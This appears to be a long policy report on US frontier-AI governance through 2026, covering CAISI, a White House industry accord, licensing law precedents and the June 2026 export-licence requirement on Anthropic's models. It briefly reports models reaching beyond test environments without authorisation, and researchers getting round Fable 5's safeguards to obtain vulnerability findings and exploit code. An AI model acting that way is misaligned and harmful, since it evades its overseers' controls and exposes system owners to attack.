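On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and within a month CAISI had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

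### Why the agreements survived

Anthropic and OpenAI wanted the testing agreements they signed in 2024. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the time that government testing strengthened the company's ability to find and reduce risks. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that it was important for testing to happen "at the national level", SC Media reported. That same week, California's legislature was passing an AI safety bill, SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed partly because it thought the federal government should handle the matter. Voluntary federal testing gives a company a good argument against compulsory state rules. OpenAI was still defending CAISI in June 2026, when it asked for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities.

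National security also helped the centre survive. Trump's officials kept the tests for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, while wider social questions received less attention, as one would expect if security was the reason for keeping the centre. The TRAINS Taskforce, another Biden creation, also survived.

Low cost is a weaker explanation for CAISI's survival. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), so closing it would save almost nothing. That made CAISI easy to keep, but it wasn't a reason to keep it, since in 2025 the administration tried to close other bodies with modest budgets, such as the United States Institute of Peace.

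Low visibility probably helped the agreements more than it helped the centre. Few people knew the terms, so there was little to attack, whereas the institute was prominent enough for Lutnick to rename it and for dozens of organisations to lobby for it. Publicity did bring trouble in May 2026, when White House officials told CAISI to take down its announcement of the three new agreements while they completed Trump's order on frontier models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. NIST had already emailed the text to its subscribers.

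Company interest and security use together best explain why the agreements lasted. Both could weaken by 2029, and company interest would weaken fastest if a new president tried to attach more consequences to the test results. Developers like a test that gives them expert advice and leaves the launch date to them, but they would have much less reason to volunteer if a bad result could delay a product for three months. The agreements lasted partly because they required so little of companies, so their survival is poor evidence that a stricter arrangement would last in the same form.

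### Trouble without a handover

CAISI's worst period came well after the change of president. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST director Arvind Raman took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

In June Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out Trump's order. CAISI kept testing privately. The Hindustan Times article describes a struggle inside the administration, in which some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House memorandum on national security that month left CAISI out of its section on AI threats. Concern for national security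 had helped to save the testing, but it could now move the testing to other agencies, which would be less likely to share their findings.

Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees would alter or bury findings, while others thought the centre might gain influence and money by being closer to the president. An informal reporting line is easy to create and easy for the next president to drop. Scale could publish DualChem under its own name, although the centre's reports had stopped. Results held by a company partner are harder for the White House to suppress, but the public depends on the company to release them.

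On 25 June a House committee advanced a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Supporters will have to reintroduce the bill if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### The framework nobody can read

The White House finished the framework for the 30-day reviews under Executive Order 14409 by the deadline of 1 August 2026. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. The framework is not classified, unlike the benchmarks and thresholds, but the White House declined to release it, name who had seen it or say when companies would start using it. In mid-October Conner was still asking whether it bars developers from sharing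 models with foreign governments. The answer matters for Britain, because its testers had worked closely with the American institute from the start.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the arrangement works like a licence even though Congress never authorised one. Officials decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when everybody else may have it. His evidence includes OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and its wait for approval to launch widely. He imagines an administration secretly accepting one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and refusing the other's. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the public would struggle to find out if it did.

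Conner's comparison with a licence fairly describes the pressure on companies. Legally, though, the framework differs greatly from a licence, because a company that waits for approval has technically chosen to wait and may have no decision to challenge in court.

Secrecy makes that problem worse. Courts sometimes require agencies to follow their own rules, as the Supreme Court did in *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), but a challenger has to show what the rule was. A developer that had received a copy of the document could try. A rival that the government had treated differently, or a researcher who thought officials had skipped a test, would have almost no evidence to show a judge. Anyone can request the document under the Freedom of Information Act, but officials could try to withhold it as confidential advice or company information.

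The government's position is also weaker. Under federal law, an agency generally cannot penalise someone for ignoring a policy that it should have published but did not, unless that person had actual notice of it. A later administration could therefore use the framework only against companies that had seen it, and would still need a statute to make it compulsory.

The officials who take over in January 2029 will probably find the framework in agency files, and could rewrite it as quietly as they could stop the reviews. Publishing the unclassified part would have little downside and would at least let Congress and voters compare the earlier version with any new one.

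### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page pledge at the White House. It is known as both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May, did not sign.

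The companies agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and after release. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
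2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator who checks the same things independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The first point addressed a real problem, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. Mascellino counts four cases of unauthorised access by Claude models alone.

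Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. The signatories wrote that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but that they were committed to the steps either way. Zuckerberg told reporters the accord was "a start".

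The first dates came on 3 December, when members of Trump's AI task force met the companies. SpaceX attended for xAI, which it had bought earlier in the year. According to CNA, the companies agreed to these deadlines:

| Deadline | What the companies should have done |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Formed the internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a process for putting the internal controls in place |
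| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim to" have had the board committee meet to review compliance |

Oddly, companies are to hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the auditors to check. The standards are also internal, so six companies could adopt six different sets and all comply. The announcement due by 31 December is the easiest item for outsiders to verify, because they need only check whether a company has made it.

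A broken pledge could still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's false public promise as deception, as it did with Facebook's privacy promises, and a commission under the next president could review the signatories' past public statements. Duball noticed that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, naming the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. A case would also be hard to win. The commission would need to show that the promise mattered to customers and was specific enough to be false, which is difficult when the pledge says "aim to". Companies with shareholders face a similar risk if they tell investors that they comply when they do not.

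### What happened to the 2023 commitments

Biden had tried something similar on 21 July 2023, when he announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in 2024. They promised to have insiders and outsiders test new models before release, to protect model weights, to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to report publicly what their models could and could not do. They also promised to develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and images.

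These commitments belonged to the companies, so Trump did not need to revoke them. The original seven companies had written that they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Congress and federal agencies never produced such regulations, so on a plain reading the commitments still stand. After January 2025, however, the White House had no stake in a Biden initiative, and no agency was responsible for checking compliance.

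Compliance had been uneven anyway. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies on their public disclosures. The average was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A company that protected its weights well but disclosed nothing about it would also score zero, so these figures partly measure openness. They still show how little the public could verify two years after the promises.

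The promise of outside testing held up best, at least for the companies that signed agreements with the AI Safety Institute. NIST said in 2024 that the testing would build on the 2023 commitments. The promise then had the support of a government office with staff, a budget and a working relationship with the companies, and that office had its own reasons to continue after Biden left. No comparable office supported the promises on watermarking and weight security.

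Five of the six companies in Trump's accord had signed Biden's commitments; xAI had not. The accord includes an auditor, a board committee and dates, which the 2023 text lacked. But its four layers include no public report on a model's capabilities, so outsiders may find it harder to assess. As of early November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies, according to the Associated Press. The December meeting set dates, but no announced inspector will check whether the companies meet them.

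### The case for self-regulation

Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

The usual argument for self-regulation is that developers understand their models better than officials do and can change their methods faster than Congress can change a law. Trump made the first point to reporters, saying it was "very hard" for an outsider to "get into these models" because they are so complex. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, gave an example of the second when he said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in a House task force report that was less than two years old. Self-regulation may also suit a country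 whose presidents keep cancelling each other's policies, since a company can keep its internal audit team when the administration changes.

Critics reply that the companies' incentives are the problem. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers, which harms the public. A company might want strong controls and still weaken them when a rival launches first. Outside evaluators can do little about this if the company decides what they may see and whether to hire them again, and the Associated Press reports that the big developers control both.

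The disagreement is partly about whether a company would keep an expensive control that its rivals had dropped. The 2023 record gives the critics some support, because companies did worst on weight security, which is expensive and hard for customers to see. But self-regulation with better auditors might do better. Listed American companies also choose and pay their own financial auditors, and after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, Congress created a separate board in 2002 to inspect those auditors and set their standards. The accord has no such board. Creating one with power to inspect and discipline AI auditors would require a statute, and a president who disliked the board would then have to persuade Congress to abolish it.

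## Licences granted under an act of Congress

A company can lose its licence if it breaks the conditions, whereas a developer that ignored the White House accord of September 2026 would lose no official permission, because the accord granted none. A licence is also much harder to cancel than an executive order. But Congress wrote the rules on cancelling licences mainly to protect companies from officials, and those rules do little to protect a licence's conditions.

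### From application to withdrawal

A new kind of licence starts with a statute. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that existing law gives no agency the power to approve or block AI models in general. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it takes on a question of great economic or political importance. Once Congress has passed a licensing law, the agency normally writes a rule listing what applicants must show, and companies then apply.

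The Administrative Procedure Act then requires the agency, at a minimum, to decide within a reasonable time and with "due regard" for the rights of everyone the decision affects, according to the text on GovInfo, the government's publishing site. If the licensing law calls for a formal hearing, the agency holds one. It can refuse the licence, grant it, or grant it with conditions. It can later amend those conditions, at the company's request or on its own initiative, within any limits the licensing law sets.

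Section 558(c) of the Act requires an agency to take two steps before it starts proceedings to withdraw, suspend, revoke or annul a licence. It must tell the holder in writing which facts or conduct may justify the action, and give the holder an opportunity to show that it complies or to start complying. A company that has broken a condition therefore normally gets a second chance. The agency can skip both steps if the company broke the rules wilfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires faster action. An AI regulator that believed a model could help somebody make a biological weapon would have a good case for using the safety exception.

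Section 558(c) does not guarantee a hearing, but licensing laws often do. According to OpenJurist's *7 USC 252*, for example, the agriculture secretary can revoke a warehouse's federal licence for a material violation or exorbitant prices, but only after giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

The notice rule in *5 U.S.C. § 558* (FindLaw) doesn't cover amendments, so an agency can delete a safety condition from a licence without triggering the rule. It doesn't cover expiry either, but under the same section, if the holder of a licence for a continuing activity applies to renew it in time, the old licence stays in force until the agency decides. The Indian Point 2 reactor near New York City ran this way for almost five years after its licence term ended in September 2013.

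Mark and Scher suggest that AI licences should lapse unless the company renews them, because an indefinite licence gives its holder an indefinite legal claim. This would have a limited effect because, under the renewal rule, a licence stays in force until officials decide on the renewal application. An administration could not shut down a developer it disliked by ignoring its application, and a developer could keep operating under outdated conditions for years while officials considered new ones.

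### Nuclear power licences

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbids running a reactor without a licence from what is now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A power plant's first licence lasts up to forty years, and its conditions include detailed technical requirements, such as which safety pumps must be working before the reactor may run.

The commission can revoke a licence for any of these reasons:

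- the company made a material false statement in its application;
- the commission has learned something that would have justified refusing the licence in the first place;
- the company has not built or run the plant as its licence requires;
- the company has broken the Act or the commission's rules.

The Act also requires the commission to follow section 558(c). A change of president is not a ground for revoking a licence, and even serious misconduct rarely leads to revocation. In March 1987 the commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant restarted in 1989 under the same licence.

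The Act gives outsiders unusually strong rights. The commission must grant a hearing to any person "whose interest may be affected" when it grants, suspends, revokes or amends a licence. In cases about building or running a reactor, it has generally presumed that people living within about 50 miles qualify. That presumption would be hard to copy for AI, because a model's users and victims could be anywhere. Congress could still open an AI agency's hearings to a wide group, because the constitutional limits on who may sue apply to courts, not agencies.

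The hearing right is weaker for people who want stricter conditions. In 1982 the commission ordered the owner of the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts to improve its management. The state's attorney general asked for a hearing to argue that the order did not go far enough. The commission refused, and in 1983 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal, because the proceeding concerned only whether the commission should have issued that order.

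Congress has also made conditions easier to relax. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the commission let the plant's owner release radioactive krypton gas without first holding the hearing that residents had requested. An appeals court sided with the residents in 1980. In 1983 Congress changed the law so that a licence amendment can take effect before any hearing if the commission finds that it involves "no significant hazards". Plant owners request most amendments, so this gives them a quick way to loosen their conditions.

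Adding conditions is harder. The Act lets the commission change the terms of existing licences through new rules, but the commission limited its own power with a "backfitting" rule, which took its lasting form in 1988. The rule let it require new equipment or procedures only if they would substantially improve safety and the improvement justified the cost. It could ignore cost if the change was necessary for "adequate protection" of the public. The commission relied on that exception in March 2012, a year after the Fukushima disaster, when it ordered American plants to prepare backup equipment to cool their fuel without normal power. An AI regulator with a similar rule might struggle to update its conditions, because it would have to show a substantial benefit each time testing methods improved.

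A new president can order the commission to rewrite its rules, as Trump did in May 2025, when he gave it eighteen months to complete a wholesale revision. His order called for a simpler hearing process and stricter limits on the commission's power to demand design changes during construction. But the grounds for revoking a licence and the basic right to a hearing are in the Act, so only Congress can remove them.

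### Keystone XL

The Keystone XL oil pipeline, which was to run from Canada to Nebraska, had none of these statutory protections. No act of Congress provides for permits for oil pipelines that cross the border, so presidents have issued them under their own constitutional powers, usually through the State Department. The department approved Keystone XL in March 2017, but a federal judge in Montana blocked construction in November 2018 because of gaps in the department's review. Trump signed a new permit himself in March 2019. Because the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to the president's own actions, opponents could no longer use it against the permit, and the pipeline's owner could not rely on section 558(c).

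The new permit stated that the president could revoke it at any time at his sole discretion. Biden revoked it on 20 January 2021, his first day in office, after construction had begun. The owner, TC Energy, abandoned the project that June. Texas, Montana and about twenty other states sued, but in January 2022 a judge dismissed the case as moot because the project no longer existed.

TC Energy (2024) also sought more than $15 billion in damages under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which had let foreign investors bring claims against governments before arbitrators. The agreement that replaced NAFTA in July 2020 kept this route open to existing investments for three more years. But in July 2024 a majority of the tribunal held that it could not hear the claim, because Biden had revoked the permit more than six months after NAFTA ended (Johnson, 2024, *TC Energy Loses its Keystone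 XL Claim Against US*). The tribunal never decided whether the revocation was fair. Alberta, which had also invested in the pipeline, brought a separate claim for C$1.3 billion (UNCTAD, *APMC v. United States*).

Trump cancelled Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, three and a half years after TC Energy had abandoned the project.

### The offshore wind cases

Offshore wind developers were better protected than TC Energy because they had federal leases and approvals under a statute, the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act. The Interior Department's Bureau of Ocean Energy Management grants the leases and approves each project's construction plan. On 20 January 2025 Trump halted new offshore wind leasing and told agencies to stop issuing approvals for wind projects on land and at sea. He left rights under existing leases alone but ordered a review of whether the government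 could end the leases.

On 22 August 2025 the bureau told Revolution Wind, a wind farm off Rhode Island, to stop work. The project was about 80% complete and its owners had spent about $5 billion. The order cited national security but no violation by the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Revolution Wind, LLC v. Burgum*. The company sued and told the court that the delay was costing it $2 million a day. Government lawyers later argued that the project had failed to meet some conditions of its permit.

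Judge Royce Lamberth blocked the order 31 days after the bureau issued it. He called the government's late explanations "the height of arbitrary and capricious" conduct and said the company had reasonably relied on earlier official assurances, according to gCaptain's *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*.

The Interior Department did not appeal. Instead, on 22 December it suspended five projects for 90 days, including Revolution Wind, under a regulation that expressly allows suspensions for national security. Federal judges in three districts blocked all five suspensions within six weeks. The orders that protected Revolution Wind contained little reasoning (Congressional Research Service, *Trump Administration Actions to Curtail Offshore Wind Energy Development Meet Judicial Resistance*, 2026), so they give later courts little guidance.

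In December 2025 a federal judge in Massachusetts also struck down the wider pause on approvals, in a case brought by a group of states. The agencies had given no reason for the pause except Trump's memorandum, and the judge held that they must still explain their decisions when they carry out a president's instructions. The government appealed but dropped the appeal in June 2026 (Farah and Clark, 2026, *States claim victory as Trump admin ends wind court fight*).

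Developers that had approval but had not started building did worse. Local opponents had already sued to overturn several approvals, and the government, which was defending those cases, began asking the courts to send the approvals back so it could reconsider them. In the SouthCoast Wind case, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (2025) told the court that its wish to reconsider was "reason enough".

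| Project | Construction when the government asked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SouthCoast Wind | Not started | Court agreed in November 2025 |
| Maryland Offshore Wind | Not started | Court refused in December 2025; government asked again in October 2026 |
| Atlantic Shores | Not started | Court agreed in August 2026 |
| Revolution Wind | All turbines installed | Government asked in October 2026; judge had not ruled by early November |

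The SouthCoast judge thought the developer was unlikely to suffer immediate and significant hardship, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Offshore Wind Deployment*. The government's request to re-evaluate Revolution Wind's construction and operations plan is much bolder, because the owners have now invested $6.2 billion and were completing final checks when it was filed, according to The Maritime Executive's *Trump Administration Asks Court to Let It Re-Evaluate Revolution Wind's COP*.

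Between March and August 2026 the government also agreed to pay six offshore wind leaseholders about $3.9 billion to give up their leases, on the condition that they invested in other kinds of energy, mainly oil and gas. A group of states sued over the first deal. *Third major US offshore wind farm is now fully operational* (Gallucci, 2026) reports that BloombergNEF, a research firm, has cut its forecast for American offshore wind by 2035 from 39 gigawatts to 5.9. The courts protected companies that had already built most of their projects, but they could not persuade anyone to start new ones.

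The same difference between early and late projects would probably apply to AI developers. Mark and Scher doubt that courts would recognise a developer's legal interest in a model that does not exist yet, although they think heavy spending before training might create one. A company with a licence for a model already on sale would have a much stronger case.

### Why conditions are easier to lose

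The wind companies sued to keep their permissions, but someone other than the licence holder would have to sue to keep a licence's conditions. The Supreme Court has made such suits difficult.

Courts are reluctant to review an agency's decision not to enforce a law because of *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). In that case, death row prisoners had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act against the use of drugs for lethal injections, a purpose for which it had never approved them. The FDA declined, and the Supreme Court refused to intervene. The Court reasoned that agencies have to choose where to spend limited staff and money, and that an agency that does nothing is not using its power against anybody. Congress can make such refusals reviewable by specifying in the statute when the agency must act.

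Lower courts have applied this reasoning to nuclear licences. Anyone can petition the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to take action against a plant, but courts usually will not review a refusal.

A challenger also needs standing, the right to sue. Under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), that requires a concrete injury that the government's action caused and that a court can remedy. The Court added that standing is much harder to establish when the complaint is that the government failed to regulate somebody else.

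*FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) closely matches the problem of AI licence conditions. An FDA approval counts as a licence under the Administrative Procedure Act, and the FDA had approved the abortion drug mifepristone with safety conditions. It loosened several of them in 2016, and in 2021 it stopped enforcing the requirement that patients collect the drug in person. Doctors who opposed abortion sued. The Supreme Court unanimously held that they lacked standing, because they did not prescribe or use the drug and could not show that the changes would injure them.

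Agencies can also stop enforcing permit conditions for a whole industry without changing any permit. In March 2020, the Environmental Protection Agency announced that it did not expect to seek penalties from companies that missed routine pollution monitoring and reporting because of Covid-19, though their permits still required both. Environmental groups challenged the policy and lost in July, and the agency ended it at the end of August.

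Outsiders do sometimes win, usually because Congress has given officials a specific task. A statute requires the Pentagon to finish a preliminary review of each proposed wind project within 75 days, but the Pentagon stopped reviewing projects on land in August 2025, and more than 155 of them stalled. A year later Judge Karin Immergut ordered the reviews to resume, writing that the Pentagon "cannot pick and choose which parts of this legal regime to follow" (Brown, *Judge orders Pentagon to resume wind energy project reviews*). In November 2026 the Pentagon told the court that reviews had resumed, while developers complained that new requirements still blocked their projects (National Law Review, *DOD Says Wind Project Reviews Have Resumed*). It is much harder for a judge to tell whether officials did the work properly than whether they met a deadline.

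A right to information can also provide standing. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), voters wanted the Federal Election Commission to treat a lobbying group as a political committee, which would have forced the group to disclose its finances. The Supreme Court let them sue because the law entitled them to that information and allowed challenges to the commission's refusal to act. If an AI law required the government to publish incident reports, people who wanted to read them would have a better claim to standing than people who feared an accident. The Court has since become stricter about standing, and a challenger might have to show some harm from not having the information.

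States are the other likely challengers. In the Massachusetts wind case, they established standing by showing financial losses and higher energy prices. But in *United States v. Texas* (2023) the Supreme Court held that Texas and Louisiana could not sue over federal priorities for immigration arrests, although the policy cost them money. A state would have a better chance if an agency cancelled something the state was counting on than if the agency only stopped inspecting.

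### A licence issued in 2028

Suppose Congress passes a licensing law in 2027, perhaps one like Senator Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act, and in June 2028 the Commerce Department gives a developer a five-year licence to release its most capable models. The two main conditions require the company to give the government's resident evaluators office space and early access to new models, and to report any serious incident to Commerce within 72 hours. A president who wants less oversight takes office on 20 January 2029.

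A new president could not cancel the licence or its conditions by signing an order on the first day, unless the licence had a clause like the one in the Keystone XL permit. But the president could withdraw the government's evaluators, because the licence requires the developer to admit them and does not require the government to send them. The developer could then comply fully by keeping an office available, even if no evaluators came. Similarly, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules have required plant owners to provide office space for resident inspectors, while the commission decides how many to send.

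The incident reports would probably outlast the evaluators. Within the first month of a new administration, Commerce could announce that it would not penalise missing reports, as the Environmental Protection Agency did in 2020. The company would still have a duty to report, and a later administration could penalise it for failing to do so. The company could reply that it had relied on the government's written policy, a kind of defence the Supreme Court accepted in 1973 in a case about a factory's discharges into a river. But reports cost very little to file, so a cautious company would probably keep filing them even if nobody at Commerce read them.

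The company could also ask Commerce to delete both conditions. If Congress had copied the nuclear hearing rules, outsiders could demand a hearing on the amendment. If it had also copied the 1983 change, Commerce could put the amendment into effect before holding the hearing.

Commerce could repeal the rule requiring such conditions in every licence by the end of the first year. Mark and Scher estimate up to 90 days for each of two White House reviews, with 30 to 60 days of public comment between them. Together these steps could take seven or eight months, plus the time officials need to write the repeal and answer comments. If Commerce had finished the original rule after about the middle of 2028, Congress could cancel it faster under the Congressional Review Act. If Congress had written both conditions into the statute, Commerce could not delete either, but it could still choose not to enforce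 them.

Officials could also end the reporting more slowly, by letting approval for the form expire. Government forms that go to ten or more companies generally need approval from the White House budget office, and each approval lasts three years at most. If an approval from June 2028 ran out in 2031, Commerce generally could not penalise a company for ignoring the form. Courts have usually made an exception for duties that Congress wrote into the statute itself.

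A president would find it harder to close the developer down permanently, but could quickly do it serious damage. Commerce could suspend the licence on the first day by citing public safety. The company would go to court, but Revolution Wind waited 31 days for its first ruling, longer than Anthropic's entire 19-day shutdown in June 2026. A developer could lose many of its customers in a month off the market if a rival released a better model. Judges might also hesitate longer over a warning about a new model than over one about turbines that officials had already reviewed for years. To revoke the licence permanently, Commerce would normally have to give notice and a chance to comply, so the company could usually keep its licence by fixing the problem.

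The conditions would be much stronger if the statute required Commerce to keep at least two evaluators at each licensed developer and to publish every incident report within 30 days, with redactions for trade secrets and dangerous details. A court could then order Commerce to fill an empty post or publish a late report, if the person suing had standing. A new administration would still choose the evaluators.

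## The June 2026 export licence requirement on Anthropic's models

The Commerce Department has used a 2018 export control law to put AI models under something close to a conditional licence. For eighteen days in June 2026, Anthropic needed the department's permission before any foreign national could use its two newest models. Anthropic has not needed permission since 30 June, but it made three commitments in return for the requirement being lifted, and Commerce kept the right to reimpose it.

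### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards because it was for the general public. These included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful help, such as finding security flaws. Only a small group of vetted cybersecurity partners received Mythos 5.

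By 12 June the government had learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, former White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the government warned Anthropic and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A senior White House official told Politico that the government turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours", a remark also reported by the privacy association IAPP. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable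 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow trick, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. He wrote that "until further notice" the company must apply for a licence before sending either model abroad or giving it to any "foreign person", and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both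 models off for everyone.

Lutnick loosened the requirement in two further letters:

| Date | What Lutnick did | What he reserved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 June | Required a licence for any foreign person's access to either model | The requirement had no end date |
| 26 June | Lifted the requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own; Fable 5 stayed restricted | The right to adjust the requirement if circumstances changed, and to change the list "at any time" |
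| 30 June | Withdrew the requirement for both models | The right to reconsider and reimpose it |

The organisations approved on 26 June were American and run or defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick cited "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic but did not say how the company had met his concerns.

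According to TechCentral, the 30 June letter recorded three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks in the models proactively, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to tell the government about malicious activity. Under the letter, Commerce "reserves the right to reevaluate the decisions made in this letter" and could reconsider the need for "reimposing a licence requirement" if circumstances changed "or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

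Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's measurements, blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and those go to an older model instead. Anthropic announced more specific promises than the ones Lutnick had listed. It would give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign its own technical staff to work beside government testers, and set aside computing power for their work.

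### Is using a model an export?

An "is informed" letter is a private notice from the US Commerce Department telling one company that it now needs an export licence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses these letters when it does not want to wait for a public rule. In August 2022, for example, BIS used one to tell Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China, and that October it published a rule for the whole industry. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes this sequence as common. The letters normally concern particular customers, and none had previously covered every foreigner in the world.

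One of the two provisions Lutnick cited, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. That fits the fear of a foreign spy agency using Mythos 5 to break into American networks, but it doesn't explain why a Canadian programmer needed a licence too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick did not identify any military intelligence use that the models made possible.

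The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, covers emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It allows interim controls and expressly mentions informing a person that they need a licence, so the government could use a letter. But it applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public comment. In a letter dated 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, on what basis (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

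Both provisions cover exports and similar transfers, and ordinary use of a model over the internet probably does not count as one. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, an engineer who gives a foreign colleague the plans for a restricted machine has exported them. A Fable 5 user, by contrast, receives answers to questions but does not see the model's weights or code.

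In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules. The opinions were still on its website at the end of June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

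Commerce could argue that a model's answers can reveal the technology behind it. In distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But the regulations do not restrict a similar kind of disclosure. Giving a foreign national in the United States a finished program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled person can, with much effort, reconstruct some of its source code.

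In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests a better argument. He notes that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. An answer that helped somebody build such a tool might therefore be an export. On this theory Commerce could restrict certain answers, but to ban all foreign use it would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers. Lutnick's letter did not mention particular answers. Commerce's claim to control everyday use was weak, although it had a good claim to control the models' weights.

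### The exemption from court review

Congress made that weakness hard to exploit in court. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4821, export control decisions are exempt from almost all of the Administrative Procedure Act, apart from a few matters such as penalty cases. The same exemption had let Commerce make and drop the AI Diffusion Rule quickly. Because of it, Commerce did not have to give Anthropic the warning and chance to comply in June that section 558(c) of the Act usually requires. Nor could a court set the letter aside as arbitrary under the Act, so the rulings in *Regents*, which protected immigrants, and *State Farm*, which made regulators reconsider airbags, would not have helped.

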